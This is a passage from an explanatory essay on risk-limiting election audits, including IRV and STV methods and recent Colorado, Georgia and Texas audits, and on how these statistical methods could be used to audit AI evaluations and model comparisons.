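Parliaments have the same two layers. In India's 2014 election, the Bharatiya Janata Party won 282 of the 543 seats in the lower house, 10 more than the 272 needed for a majority. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* uses these results to simulate an audit of the majority alone. If fewer than 272 of the reported wins were correct, at least 11 of the 282 were wrong. The auditors can therefore leave some seats unconfirmed, as long as they have strong evidence against every possible set of 11 wrong seats.

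Each seat has its own gambler, who bets that the party won it. The auditors sample each seat separately, so they can multiply the gamblers' fortunes and still have a fair bet. They confirm the majority when the product of the 11 smallest fortunes reaches 20 dollars. If the party really lost some set of 11 seats, the product of the fortunes for those seats has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, and the product of the 11 smallest fortunes can't exceed it.

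In the simulations, confirming all 282 seats took about 250 million ballots out of 282 million, because a few seats were extremely close. Confirming the majority usually took a few hundred thousand. The audit still worked when three or five of the reported wins were false, but one version that concentrated on the seats with the weakest evidence then needed 3.8 million ballots instead of about 400,000, because it drew so many of them from seats the party had lost.

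The experts have less to check when A has won more topics than it needs for a majority. If A had won 36 of the 50 topics, 11 of those wins would have to be wrong before A lost its majority. With only 26 wins, the experts would have to confirm every one, including the topic that A won by four pairs.

### An early step that changes the later ones

In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. Officials count the first choices, remove the candidate with the fewest, and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until one candidate remains. *Doing More With Less* gives an example with 60 ballots in which Dee wins. The right half of the table shows the count with one voter's ranking changed from (Bob, Cal, Dee) to (Cal, Dee).

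| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Changed: round 1 | Changed: round 2 | Changed: round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 41 |
| Bob | 10 | 10 | out | 9 | out | out |
| Cal | 9 | out | out | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Dee | 15 | 24 | 30 | 15 | 15 | out |

Bob now goes out first instead of Cal, and Bob's ballots lift Cal above Dee. Dee goes out next, and Ali wins. Changing one ballot is enough to change the winner, even though Dee's four-vote lead in the original final round suggests that it would take two.

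Auditors don't have to confirm every elimination, because many don't affect who wins. Heitzmann (2026), in *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections*, describes a 2024 city council contest in Portland, Oregon, where two candidates tied for last place in the sixth round with 1,141 votes each. Only a full count could show which of them should have been eliminated first. But the other was certain to be eliminated soon afterwards, so the order had no effect on who won.

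*RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) introduced a method that searches for a set of assertions that together rule out every elimination order with a different winner. Some assertions state that X has more votes than Y when only a certain group of candidates remains, so X can't be eliminated next. Others state that X has more first choices than Y could collect while X is still in the contest, so X can't be eliminated before Y. Each assertion compares the numbers of two kinds of ballot, so auditors can test it like a contest between two candidates.

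*You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of RAIRE on only the postal ballots from the 2019 race for San Francisco district attorney. Suzy Loftus finished first on those ballots, although Chesa Boudin won the election overall. The other candidates were Nancy Tung and Leif Dautch. Four candidates can be eliminated in 24 different orders, counting the winner as last, and 18 of these orders end with someone other than Loftus winning.

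One assertion, that Loftus can't go out before Dautch, rules out 12 of the 18. In the remaining six, Dautch goes out before Loftus, but Loftus still loses. Three more assertions rule those out.

| Orders still possible | Assertion that rules them out |
|---|---|
| Dautch, Loftus, then Tung and Boudin in either order | Loftus is not last when only Dautch has gone |
| Dautch and Boudin in either order, then Loftus, and Tung wins | Loftus beats Tung when only those two remain |
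| Dautch and Tung in either order, then Loftus, and Boudin wins | Loftus beats Boudin when only those two remain |

These four assertions establish that Loftus won, but not who came second or who was eliminated first. Blom, Conway and colleagues include all four in an alternative set based on preliminary results. The set they tested had 11 assertions, all about who would be eliminated next. A sample of 200 ballots confirmed them with an estimated risk of 0.3 percent.

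RAIRE can't help with the 60-ballot contest. Changing one ballot changes the winner, so any set of assertions that guarantees Dee's win must include at least one that the same change would make false.

### Auditing without the machine's verdicts

RAIRE uses the machine's reading of each ballot to choose its assertions. Officials who count by hand, as in most of Australia's lower-house elections, have no such readings. If the readings exist but contain many errors, RAIRE can choose assertions that are false even though the reported winner is correct, and the audit then becomes an unnecessary full count. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) introduces AWAIRE, a method that avoids both problems.

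AWAIRE directly tests the elimination orders that would produce a different winner. Each order can be the true one only if certain requirements hold. With four candidates, each order has six requirements, one for each pair of candidates, stating that the one who lasted longer had more votes when the other was eliminated. If the auditors refute one requirement, they can dismiss the whole order.

The auditors don't know beforehand which requirement will be easiest to refute, so a gambler spreads the money over bets against all six and moves it towards the bets that are paying off as the readings come in. Here the bets are averaged instead of multiplied, because all six depend on the same ballots. If that elimination order is the true one, none of the six bets has a positive expected gain, and neither does any mixture chosen before seeing the next ballot. The auditors confirm the winner when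 the gambler for every rival order has reached the target.

The number of possible elimination orders grows very quickly with the number of candidates. Ek and colleagues' software handled up to six candidates, which allow 600 orders that end with a different winner from the one reported. AWAIRE could still suit an evaluator who ranked a few models by successive elimination and recorded only the winner.

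### When ballots change value

Under the single transferable vote, a candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to other candidates. In practice, all of the winner's ballots move to their next choices at a reduced value. This value usually depends on how many votes the winner had when they reached the quota, so the timing of the win affects how much those ballots count afterward.

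In *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2024) constructed a contest in which the same ballots can give the second seat to different candidates, depending on when officials award the first. Five candidates have 1,000 votes each and no chance of winning. If officials remove all five before awarding any seats, one candidate takes the second seat, but if they seat the leader first, another candidate takes it.

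In 2012, for example, the Scottish ward of Almond and Earn elected three councillors. The quota was 923, and Henry Anderson reached it with 923.37 votes. Under the rule in force, Anderson's surplus was only 0.37 of a vote, and Anderson could receive no more votes. When another candidate was eliminated in the next round, votes worth 39.51 that listed Anderson next could not be transferred.

Heitzmann shows that if Anderson had had 0.37 of a vote less, Anderson would have won later and with a larger surplus. Enough of that surplus would have gone to Wilma Lumsden, from the same party, to put her ahead of Alan Jack, who led her by 14 votes and took the last seat. Changing a single ballot can cause this, so confirming the result would take a full count.

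Meek's method is a version of the same voting system that lets winners keep receiving votes and recalculates the quota and surpluses in every round, so the timing of a win has no lasting effect. On the same ballots, Meek's method gives Lumsden the last seat, and the narrowest margin an auditor would have to check is about 47 votes. The rule for combining votes can therefore determine whether an audit is practical, and evaluators, unlike election officials, can usually choose their own rule.

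Heitzmann audits these contests with a graph. Each point is a stage the count might reach, defined by which candidates have won and which are still in the running. From the starting point, software adds every next step that could occur if the tallies were wrong by up to a chosen amount, such as 40 votes, and does the same from each new point. If every path through the graph ends with the same winners, the auditors only have to show that the true count stays within the graph.

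As with SHANGRLA's assertions, they can test each possible exit at the full risk limit because they must rule out every one.

The risk of error grows when any one of several tests is enough to confirm a verdict. Suppose a wrong verdict requires nine conditions to hold, and auditors confirm the verdict as soon as one of nine tests rules out its condition. In Heitzmann's simulation of this rule, each test had an error rate of about 4 percent, but the audit reached the wrong conclusion 30 percent of the time. Auditors can prevent this by choosing in advance which one condition to test, or by dividing the risk limit among all nine. An evaluator who searches a tree of judgments for any one node that seems to settle the matter runs the same risk.

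### How far graph audits reach

The earliest work on this voting system, *A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, covered only two-seat contests. Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, extended this work to more seats and tested it on over 500 Scottish contests. As the number of seats rose, the audits became substantially less likely to be able to confirm every winner, although they could quite often confirm most of them.

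Heitzmann (2026), in *STV Audit Graphs*, simulated audits of 26 contests, including Australian Senate elections for six seats. In each contest, 2 percent of the machine's records were wrong. A test that only counted relevant mismatches succeeded in eight contests, while a second test that also used the direction of each error succeeded in 25. For the Senate election in Victoria, the second test needed 20,508 of about 4.1 million ballots. It failed only in a local contest whose last round was decided by 21 votes out of nearly 20,000.

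The more successful test has a weaker guarantee than the betting methods. It relies on approximate confidence intervals, and the auditors must fix the sample size in advance. The graphs can also become too large to compute when there are 20 or more candidates. Even deciding whether one ballot could change the result is NP-hard for this voting system, so no known method is fast for every election.

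### The margin of a tree

The margin of an evaluation tree is the smallest number of wrong leaf judgments that can reverse the result at the root. *Doing More With Less* uses the same measure for election records.

In a tree with ten levels of nodes above the leaves, where every node above the leaves has three children and adopts the answer that at least two of them give, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. If the judge answers yes at every leaf, the root is also yes. Reversing the root requires changing at least two of its three children, then at least two children of each of those, and so on down to the leaves. The minimum is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, or 1.7 percent of the total.

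Experts can now treat the leaves as a flat list. If 1,024 or more were wrong, the chance of drawing *n* leaves at random, with replacement, and finding no error would be at most

(1 − 1,024/59,049)ⁿ.

This drops below 5 percent at *n* = 172, so checking 172 leaves and finding no errors rules out a reversal at a 5 percent risk limit.

Suppose the root is yes only if every leaf is yes. An evaluator might use this rule to certify that no step in a long plan is dangerous. An error in any one of the 59,049 leaves would reverse the verdict. Even if the experts never read the same leaf twice, they must read 95 percent of the leaves to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single error. The table compares these rules with a single majority vote over all the leaves, assuming the judge answered yes everywhere.

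| Rule | Wrong leaves needed to reverse the root | Clean readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One majority vote over all leaves | 29,525 | 5 |
| Majorities of three, ten levels deep | 1,024 | 172 |
| Every leaf must be yes | 1 | 56,097 |

Layers of majorities are therefore harder to audit than one large vote, but the sample needed grows more slowly than the tree. Each extra level triples the number of leaves but increases the sample by only about half. A tree with 20 levels has about 3.5 billion leaves, and roughly 10,000 clean readings are enough to audit it.

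The figure of 1,024 assumes that all the leaves agree, which is the most favourable case. If the children of every yes node split two to one, a single wrong leaf can reverse the root. In the extreme case, just 1,024 leaves support the verdict and the other 58,025 oppose it. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the margin from the actual answers, which is easy for a majority-of-three tree. Reversing a leaf takes one change. Reversing a node takes the fewest leaf changes that would give two of its children the opposite answer, and a child that already gives that answer needs none.

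Even when the margin is small, experts can sometimes confirm a verdict by reading a small share of the leaves. In the extreme case, 1,024 leaves support the verdict and 58,025 oppose it. The experts can read only the supporting leaves, and if those are all right, the root is right whatever the correct values of the others. This works for any yes verdict from such a tree, because some set of 1,024 leaves always guarantees it. Reading such a set has no sampling risk, whereas 172 random readings have a risk of up to 5 percent.

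An AI judge's ordinary error rate is a bigger obstacle. If the judge is wrong on 4 percent of leaves, about 2,360 answers are wrong, more than twice the margin, so a mismatch audit would almost certainly become a full count even if the root is right. If the errors were independent, the first layer of majorities would cut the error rate to about 0.5 percent and the second to less than 0.01 percent. But a single model usually answers all the leaves, and it may make the same mistake on every leaf that raises a similar issue. If those leaves are close together in the tree, their errors can carry up to the root. The audit has to allow for that arrangement because the experts can't rule it out beforehand.

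### How far one leaf can move the root

Stark requires a limit on the error in each item. Elections meet this requirement easily because no ballot counts for more than one vote. In a tree of judgments, a leaf's yes-or-no answer can have a very large effect higher up, so the limit has to apply to the answer's effect on the root.

Suppose the root is a score that must fall by *m* to change the verdict, and that changing one leaf can never move it by more than *c*, whatever the other leaves are. Correcting the wrong leaves one at a time then shows that

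wrong leaves needed ≥ *m*/*c*.

If the root is the plain average of 10,000 marks from 0 to 10, one mark can move it by at most 0.001, so *c* is 0.001. A system that scores 7.4 against a pass mark of 7 should have failed only if at least 400 marks are wrong, and experts could rule that out at a 5 percent risk limit by checking about 75 marks and finding no errors. If one leaf can move the score by 0.4 or more, a wrong pass guarantees only that at least one leaf is wrong, and the experts again have to read 95 percent of the leaves.

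A lopsided tree can give one leaf far more weight than the others, even when every node takes a simple average. If the root averages two children, one a single leaf and the other a summary of 9,999 leaves, the single leaf counts for half of the result. A uniform sample of 75 leaves would almost certainly miss it. The experts should always read such leaves, or draw each leaf with a probability proportional to its weight.

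Heitzmann's bounds on election margins need a similar condition, that the shares of a ballot never add up to more than one vote. The condition can fail at some points on an audit graph, where the calculation treats two candidates as winners although they have not reached the quota. Allowing for the extra weight when calculating the margin corrects this. The correction mattered in only one of the 26 contests, where it lowered the usable margin from 75 votes to 73.

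### When an AI writes the answers in between

In many evaluation trees, a language model at each node reads the answers from its child nodes and writes a new answer. An audit of the leaves can still support the root's answer, but only under strict conditions. The evaluator must know what each node would have answered if its children had been correct, and must be able to show that a few wrong leaves could not have changed the root's answer. Each node's answer must also be correct whenever its children's answers are.

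The first two conditions can be met if every answer is yes or no. A node with three children then has eight possible inputs. If the model, the prompt and any random settings are fixed, the evaluator can run all eight before the audit and publish the results. For the ten-level tree of 29,524 nodes, that takes 236,192 runs. The published results give a rule for each node, and the evaluator can try to calculate the margin from these rules. This is impractical when the answers are paragraphs, because there are far too many possible inputs to run, and a small change of wording in one leaf might change everything above it.

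The last condition is harder to meet. Election law defines what it means to win, so applying it to correct ballots gives the correct winner. No such rule makes a language model's summary correct. The model can draw a bad conclusion from correct answers, and checking the leaves would not reveal the error, so the experts have to check the nodes as well.

They could do this by following random paths down the tree. They start at the root and check whether its conclusion follows from the answers its three children gave. Then they choose one child at random, check its conclusion in the same way, and continue until they reach a leaf, which they read in full. Suppose that a node whose conclusion does follow can be wrong only if at least two of its children are wrong. If the root is wrong, the experts will either find a fault there or have at least a two-thirds chance of moving to a wrong child. The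 same applies at every level, so

P(one path finds a fault | the root is wrong) ≥ (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

This is the same share as before, so finding no fault in 172 independently chosen paths limits the risk to 5 percent. The paths overlap near the top of the tree, so the experts would make about 1,070 different checks on average. The errors don't have to be independent, since only the choice of paths is random. This is an inference from the election methods, and nobody appears to have tested it.

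The result depends heavily on the assumption that it takes two wrong children to make a node wrong. If one is enough, as when every part of a plan must be safe, the chance that a path leads to a fault may be as low as (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The experts would then have to check almost the whole tree.

Even a complete check of this kind can miss an omission. Each function in a program may be harmless by itself while two of them together delete a user's files. If no leaf covers the combination, the verdict "safe" is wrong even though every leaf may be right and every conclusion may seem to follow. Wu and colleagues' book summaries give some reason to worry about this, since the summaries of whole books were much worse than the individual steps that produced them. To catch an omission, experts would have to judge some of the original tasks without relying on the tree, but evaluators often build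 a tree because nobody can do that.

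## When the sample does not confirm the outcome

After each batch of readings, auditors can confirm the outcome if the evidence has reached the target, read more items, or go straight to a full count. They can't declare a different winner just because the sample points to one. A risk-limiting audit needs a full count as a fallback, and experts who can't judge a task without the tree can't do one.

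A risk-limiting audit must never change a correct outcome, and only a full count can ensure that. Suppose A really won 52 percent of the 20,000 pairs. After 100 expert readings, there is about a 31 percent chance that B is ahead in the sample. If the experts could announce B on that evidence, they would replace many correct results with wrong ones. A stricter test would make this rarer but could not rule it out.

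Auditors can switch to a full count whenever they like, even out of impatience. Doing so may waste work, but it can't raise the risk that a wrong outcome stands. A wrong outcome stands only if auditors confirm it from a sample, and switching early can reduce the number of possible samples that would lead them to confirm it but can't increase it.

Stopping early and accepting the result is much riskier. Suppose there is money for 2,000 expert readings, and the evaluator announces A if it runs out. A wrong result then stands whether or not the test passes, so the risk is 100 percent. The evaluator could reduce the risk by paying for a full count whenever the sample favours B. But if A really lost with 49 percent of the pairs, about 18 percent of samples would still not favour B, so the wrong result would stand. If A lost by only a few pairs, about half of samples would not favour B.

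A deadline can have the same effect as a budget. Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit* (2026) gave auditors in Georgia's largest county until November 17 to finish auditing an election held on November 3. That may be enough time to confirm a clear result. If the audit hasn't confirmed the outcome by then, officials must keep counting for the risk limit to hold.

### Colorado, Georgia and Texas

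Colorado held its first statewide risk-limiting audit after the 2017 election. In each county, a board of one Democrat and one Republican reads the sampled ballots and enters the votes into software, which compares them with the machine's records. Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains that discrepancies large enough to affect the margin lead to a second audit round. The state can then hold as many rounds as it needs or order a full recount.

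Coloradans cast nearly 2.74 million ballots in November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). The audit confirmed the results it checked and found no discrepancies caused by voting system errors. Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) reports that the state has found no such discrepancy since the audits began.

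In 2020, Georgia's machine count put Joe Biden 0.3 percent ahead of Donald Trump, and officials decided that such a close result required counting every ballot by hand. Audit boards in all 159 counties sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots in nine days. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) calls this the largest hand count in US history.

The margin alone didn't make a full count necessary. At a 5 percent risk limit, auditors comparing individual ballots with their machine records could have confirmed an outcome with a 0.3 percent margin in about 2,000 readings if they found no errors. Without a machine record for each ballot, they would have needed ballot polling, which would have taken about 670,000 readings on average.

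Experts disagree about whether Georgia's count was a risk-limiting audit. Such an audit can read every ballot, but its hand count must be able to replace the machine result, and the paper ballots must show what the voters chose. Stark has said that Georgia's count did not qualify because most Georgians vote on touchscreen machines that print the ballot, and voters may not notice if the printout is wrong.

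Since then, Georgia has mostly audited random batches. For the 2024 presidential election, counties counted 442 batches by hand, and 381 matched the machine totals exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The discrepancies in the other 61 would have forced a full count under the older rule that any error requires one. With a 5 percent risk limit, the audit could still confirm the outcome despite them.

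The much larger November 2026 audit covered 20 contests, including all 14 congressional races. Auditors counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots and checked some ballots for more than one contest, for a total of 1,539,171 checks. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that 99.98 percent of these checks matched, leaving roughly 300 discrepancies.

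Officials said the discrepancies were within the expected error of a hand tally. That may be true, but auditors can't ignore them for that reason. The test treats the hand count as correct, so any discrepancy that favoured the reported winner has to count against the result. With so few discrepancies, this would matter only in an extremely close contest.

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit on November 18, 2026. Officials chose the US Senate race, which James Talarico had won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that counties would read randomly chosen ballots and could examine more if the first sample didn't give enough confidence. The state might eventually order a full hand recount. The audit's result does not appear to have been widely reported by early December.

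If officials can accept the reported winner after an inconclusive sample, rather than being required to order a full count, the audit has no risk limit, even if they have never used that power.

Texas also requires counties to hand count a sample of ballots and compare the totals with the electronic ones. In 2026 these counts covered the Senate race, the race for chief justice and one race chosen locally, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026). They are meant to check the voting equipment, whereas a risk-limiting audit checks whether the reported winner actually won. *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) describes post-election audits in general as tests of whether the equipment worked or officials followed the right procedures.

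### Why not count everything?

Some critics of the Texas audit wanted a full count from the start. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes. Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and asked for a hand count of the whole race.

A full count removes the sampling risk and gives exact totals, barring counting mistakes. But a sample can make that risk very small. With a 12-point margin, ballot polling at a 5 percent risk limit needs about 415 ballots on average. A limit of 0.1 percent needs about 960, and one in a million about 1,900. The Texas race had roughly 10 million votes. If a sample leaves the result in doubt, the auditors count the rest anyway, so critics and auditors disagree only about what to do when the evidence is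 already strong.

Logan also wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible. Neither kind of audit can do that, and neither can a hand count of all 10 million votes, because a ballot doesn't show who cast it.

Republicans in Boulder County, Colorado, raised a better statistical point when they complained that the audit covered only races won by wide margins. They were among the Republicans in six Colorado counties who refused to certify the 2026 results. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the refusals did not affect the outcome. The county clerk called Boulder County's refusal a political stunt, and one of the county's Republicans said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

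Still, if Boulder's Republicans are right about which races the audit covered, the audit put no limit on the risk in the close races. A comparison audit at a 5 percent risk limit can confirm a 22 percent margin with 26 readings that show no errors, but it needs 1,197 to confirm a margin of half a percent. Auditors can use the same ballots to check both races only if they keep reading until they have confirmed both.

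AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake. If an evaluator publishes 50 comparisons and audits the three clearest, the other 47 have no risk limit. Choosing at random is fairer, but if the evaluator audits one comparison in ten, each wrong result still has at least a 90 percent chance of standing, because that is the chance it isn't audited.

### If a full count costs too much

Suppose the evaluator in the running example can't pay for the 3,300 hours of a full count but can pay for 4,000 readings, a fifth of the total. If A really won 52 percent of the pairs and the experts use BRAVO, drawing with replacement, they have about a 67 percent chance of confirming A within those 4,000 readings. The evaluator needs a plan for the roughly one-in-three chance that they don't.

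The audit can reasonably end in one of three ways: the auditors fund a full count, withhold the verdict, or follow a cautious default chosen beforehand. Nobody appears to have compared these options for AI evaluations, but the definition of a risk-limiting audit shows what each one preserves. The last row of the table covers a fixed-budget audit that accepts the unconfirmed result.

| After an inconclusive sample | Largest chance of confirming a wrong claim | What happens to other wrong claims | What happens to correct claims |
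|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 5% | Experts correct them | They always stand |
| Withhold the verdict | 5% | Nobody corrects them | Some go unconfirmed |
| Cautious default | 5% | Nobody acts on them | Some have no effect |
| Accept the result | 100% | None remain | They always stand |

The procedure is a risk-limiting audit only if it requires a full count when the sample does not confirm the outcome. An evaluator may be able to afford a full count by planning a smaller evaluation. Election officials can't discard ballots to save money, but an evaluator can start with 4,000 randomly chosen prompts instead of 20,000, so that the same budget covers every pair.

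The smaller evaluation gives a less precise estimate of how the models would do on other prompts. A's share on 4,000 random prompts would typically differ by about 0.8 percentage points from its share on all the prompts they were drawn from, compared with 0.35 points for 20,000. That may be too much error for a close comparison, but when the difference between the models is clear, a smaller evaluation that experts can fully check seems better than a larger one they can't.

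Withholding the verdict keeps the 5 percent limit on the chance of confirming a wrong claim, because that limit doesn't depend on what the evaluator does when the test fails. But if B is better, nobody finds out. Readers also shouldn't take a withheld verdict as evidence against A, since this audit would fail to confirm a correct claim about a third of the time. If a leaderboard already shows A in first place, its operator has to take the claim down, because leaving it up with a note that the audit was inconclusive would let a wrong result stand.

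Georgia's election law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a risk-limiting audit as one designed to limit the risk of certifying a wrong preliminary outcome. This definition leaves out correcting a wrong outcome. An official could satisfy it by refusing to certify anything, which would leave voters without the right winner.

A cautious default helps when someone has to act without a confirmed result. Suppose B is the model in use and A is its proposed replacement. The company can decide beforehand to keep B unless the audit confirms A. Then, if A is no better than B on these pairs, the chance of switching to it is at most 5 percent. If A is better, the audit may still fail to confirm it, and users would go without the improvement.

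The same approach suits the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 percent of its tasks. By default, the developer would not release the system. This can be expensive, because a system that fails on only 0.5 percent of tasks would usually stay unreleased if the experts stopped after 299 readings. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it would be to release a system that doesn't meet the standard than to withhold one that does.

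Some decisions have no cautious option. A company choosing between two new models may have no reason to fear one mistake more than the other, and keeping an old model may be dangerous if it has a known fault. A company that keeps B also has to report this as a decision, without claiming that B is better, because that claim would overturn the reported outcome without a full count.

### Auditing the same claim again

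In an election, a full count settles the contest. An evaluator who withholds a verdict leaves it open, and the developer of A can ask for another audit. Suppose A's claim is wrong and experts audit it ten times at a 5 percent risk limit, with a fresh sample each time. The chance that it passes at least once can be as high as

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If a wrong outcome has a 5 percent chance of passing each independent audit, its chance of passing at least one is 64 percent with 20 audits and 90 percent with 45. A developer could therefore repeat the audit until one passes and publish only that one, even if every audit follows its rules.

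One remedy is to carry the evidence forward. The gambler starts each new audit with the money left from the last one, and the target stays at 20 dollars. All the audits then form one long audit with pauses, so the chance of ever confirming the wrong claim stays at or below 5 percent. If the experts draw each pair at most once, they must also keep track of the pairs they have already read and adjust the odds as before.

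This can make a correct claim harder to confirm after a bad start. Suppose the gambler finished the first audit with 40 cents. Reaching $20 now means multiplying that by 50, which takes about 4,900 more readings on average if A's true share is 52 percent. Starting again with a dollar would mean multiplying by only 20, which takes about 3,740. A developer therefore has the most to gain from a fresh start when the first audit went badly, which is a good reason not to allow one.

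If different organisations run the audits and won't share their readings, they may be unable to carry evidence forward, but they can divide the risk limit instead. If they agree on a maximum of ten audits, each can use a limit of 0.5 percent, and the total risk is at most 5 percent. Each audit then needs about 6,600 readings on average to confirm A, 77 percent more than with a 5 percent limit.

If nobody knows how many audits there will be, the first can use a limit of 2.5 percent, with the limit halved for each later audit. The limits then never add up to more than 5 percent, however many audits there are. The tenth audit would have a limit of about 0.005 percent and need about 12,400 readings on average. An evaluator could also allow only one repeat and require the developer to pay for a full count after that.

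These remedies work only if the organisations recognise when a claim is repeated. A developer could make a trivial change to A, rename it and submit it as a new model. If ten such versions are all worse than B, the chance that at least one passes is again up to 40 percent. It would be safer to give each developer a total risk limit for the year and divide it among all the models they submit.

Changing the prompts causes a different problem. Suppose A and B are equally good in general, and the developer compares them on ten separate random sets of 20,000 prompts. A has about an even chance of winning each set, so it has about a 99.9 percent chance of winning at least one. If the developer publishes only one winning set, even a full count will confirm the result, because A did win on those prompts. An audit can't correct this selective reporting, so the developer would have to publish all ten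 results.

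## Fixing the record before the sample is drawn

A developer who hides nine out of ten results chooses which claim the experts audit. Someone who knows which pairs the experts will read and can still change the records can make a wrong claim pass almost every time.

Suppose A and B are tied, and an employee of A's developer changes 400 verdicts from B to A, which produces A's 52 percent. If the employee makes the changes before the draw, experts who read 149 random pairs still have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one changed verdict. It doesn't matter which pairs the employee picks, because every pair has the same chance of entering the sample. But an employee who knew the sample in advance could avoid changing any pair in it, and one who learned it after making the changes could restore the original verdicts in the sample before the experts read them.

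This is why the guarantee covers deliberate errors as well as accidents, as long as nobody can predict the draw while the records can still change. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* describes this as a game in which an adversary may inspect every ballot, sort the ballots into batches and write the machine's records, but must finish before the auditors draw anything. The risk limit has to hold against every such adversary.

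### The inventory, the seal and the dice

*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes an audit that one observer could check from start to finish. It begins with a manifest that lists each ballot on its own line, with its identifier and contests but not its votes. Observers check that no identifier appears twice and that the number of lines listing each contest matches the number of ballots reported for it.

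Officials then publish the machine's reading of the votes, with a separate file for each contest because publishing whole ballots would help people buy votes. A sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of choices, so a buyer could ask a voter to mark an unusual combination and then look for it in the records. With separate files, anyone can still add up the votes in a contest to check the winner. If the file gives a different winner from the one announced, officials count that contest by hand.

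Each recorded vote also needs a link to its ballot, but a readable link would let people piece the whole ballots back together. Officials publish a code instead:

*y* = *H*(*b*, *u*).

Here *b* is the ballot's identifier, *u* is a long random number that officials keep secret, and *H* is a public hash function, which turns its input into a short string. Nobody can work out *b* from *y* without knowing *u*. In practice, officials also can't find a second ballot and secret number that produce the same *y*. The code is a *commitment*, meaning that it ties each recorded vote to one ballot without revealing which one.

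Only then do officials and observers create the random seed, for example by rolling dice, and use it to select lines from the manifest. Officials fetch the corresponding ballots and reveal their secret numbers. Observers recompute the codes, find the matching records and compare them with the paper ballots.

Colorado follows the same order with simpler tools. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), each county keeps a manifest independent of the voting system and checks that it lists as many ballot cards as there are machine records. Ten days after the election, the county uploads the manifest and the records, with a hash of each. Three days later, people at a public meeting take turns rolling a ten-sided die to make a seed of at least 20 digits, and the state publishes the selected ballots by midnight. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins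 Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives that year's seed as 54023377576816319259. Radcliffe reports that Texas rolled 20 ten-sided dice for its 2026 audit.

The dice have to be rolled in public, because an official who chose the seed alone could keep trying seeds until the sample missed every error. With 400 wrong verdicts among 20,000 and a sample of 149, about one seed in 20 would produce such a sample, and a computer could find one almost instantly.

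These steps cannot show that the paper ballots were genuine to begin with, so Benaloh and colleagues want officials to check first that the ballots stayed secure and that the number printed equals the total of those voted, unused and spoiled. If there isn't strong evidence of this, they want officials to declare no winner and hold the election again.

### Missing ballots

Votes and ballots do go missing. Benaloh and colleagues cite a programming error that permanently lost more than 4,000 votes in Carteret County, North Carolina, in 2004. In Humboldt County, California, volunteers and officials who rescanned the ballots from November 2008 found that the election software had silently dropped a whole batch.

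If auditors using SOBA draw a line from the manifest and can't find the ballot, they count it as a vote for the runner-up. If they find the ballot but not its machine record, they treat the record as a vote for the reported winner. Both are the worst possible assumptions for the reported winner, and neither can change a margin by more than two votes. An official who destroys a ballot to hide an error gains nothing, because auditors are still as likely to draw its line in the manifest as any other.

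Stark uses a similar rule in SHANGRLA, but the auditors first need an upper bound on the number of ballots. Without one, any number of ballots could be missing, and any candidate could be the true winner. If the bound is higher than the number of machine records, auditors add dummy records to make up the difference. Each dummy record scores one half, like a blank ballot. If auditors draw a dummy record, they score the missing ballot as 0, a vote for the loser, so the overstatement is one half.

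Suppose the evaluator in the running example loses 400 of the 20,000 pairs, or 2 percent, including both the answers and the verdicts. Let *a* be the number of lost pairs that the judge had given to A. The surviving records show 10,400 − *a* wins for A and 9,200 + *a* for B. Scoring all 400 missing pairs for B brings its total to 9,600 + *a*, so

A's remaining lead = 800 − 2*a*.

If the lost pairs split 52 to 48 like the rest, *a* is 208. A's lead falls from 800 pairs to 384, and the margin falls from 4 percent to 1.92 percent. If the judge gave all 400 to A, the lead disappears, and the experts can't confirm A however accurate the judge was. If the judge gave them all to B, the lead stays at 800.

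The experts score a missing pair against A only when they draw it, rather than subtracting all the missing pairs beforehand, but the audit still becomes much longer. With the 52 to 48 split and a judge that makes no errors, missing pairs raise the average length of a comparison audit from 149 draws to about 500. If the judge errs on 10 percent of pairs and its errors cancel out, they raise the average from about 1,500 draws with replacement to about 6,700.

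### An approximate inventory

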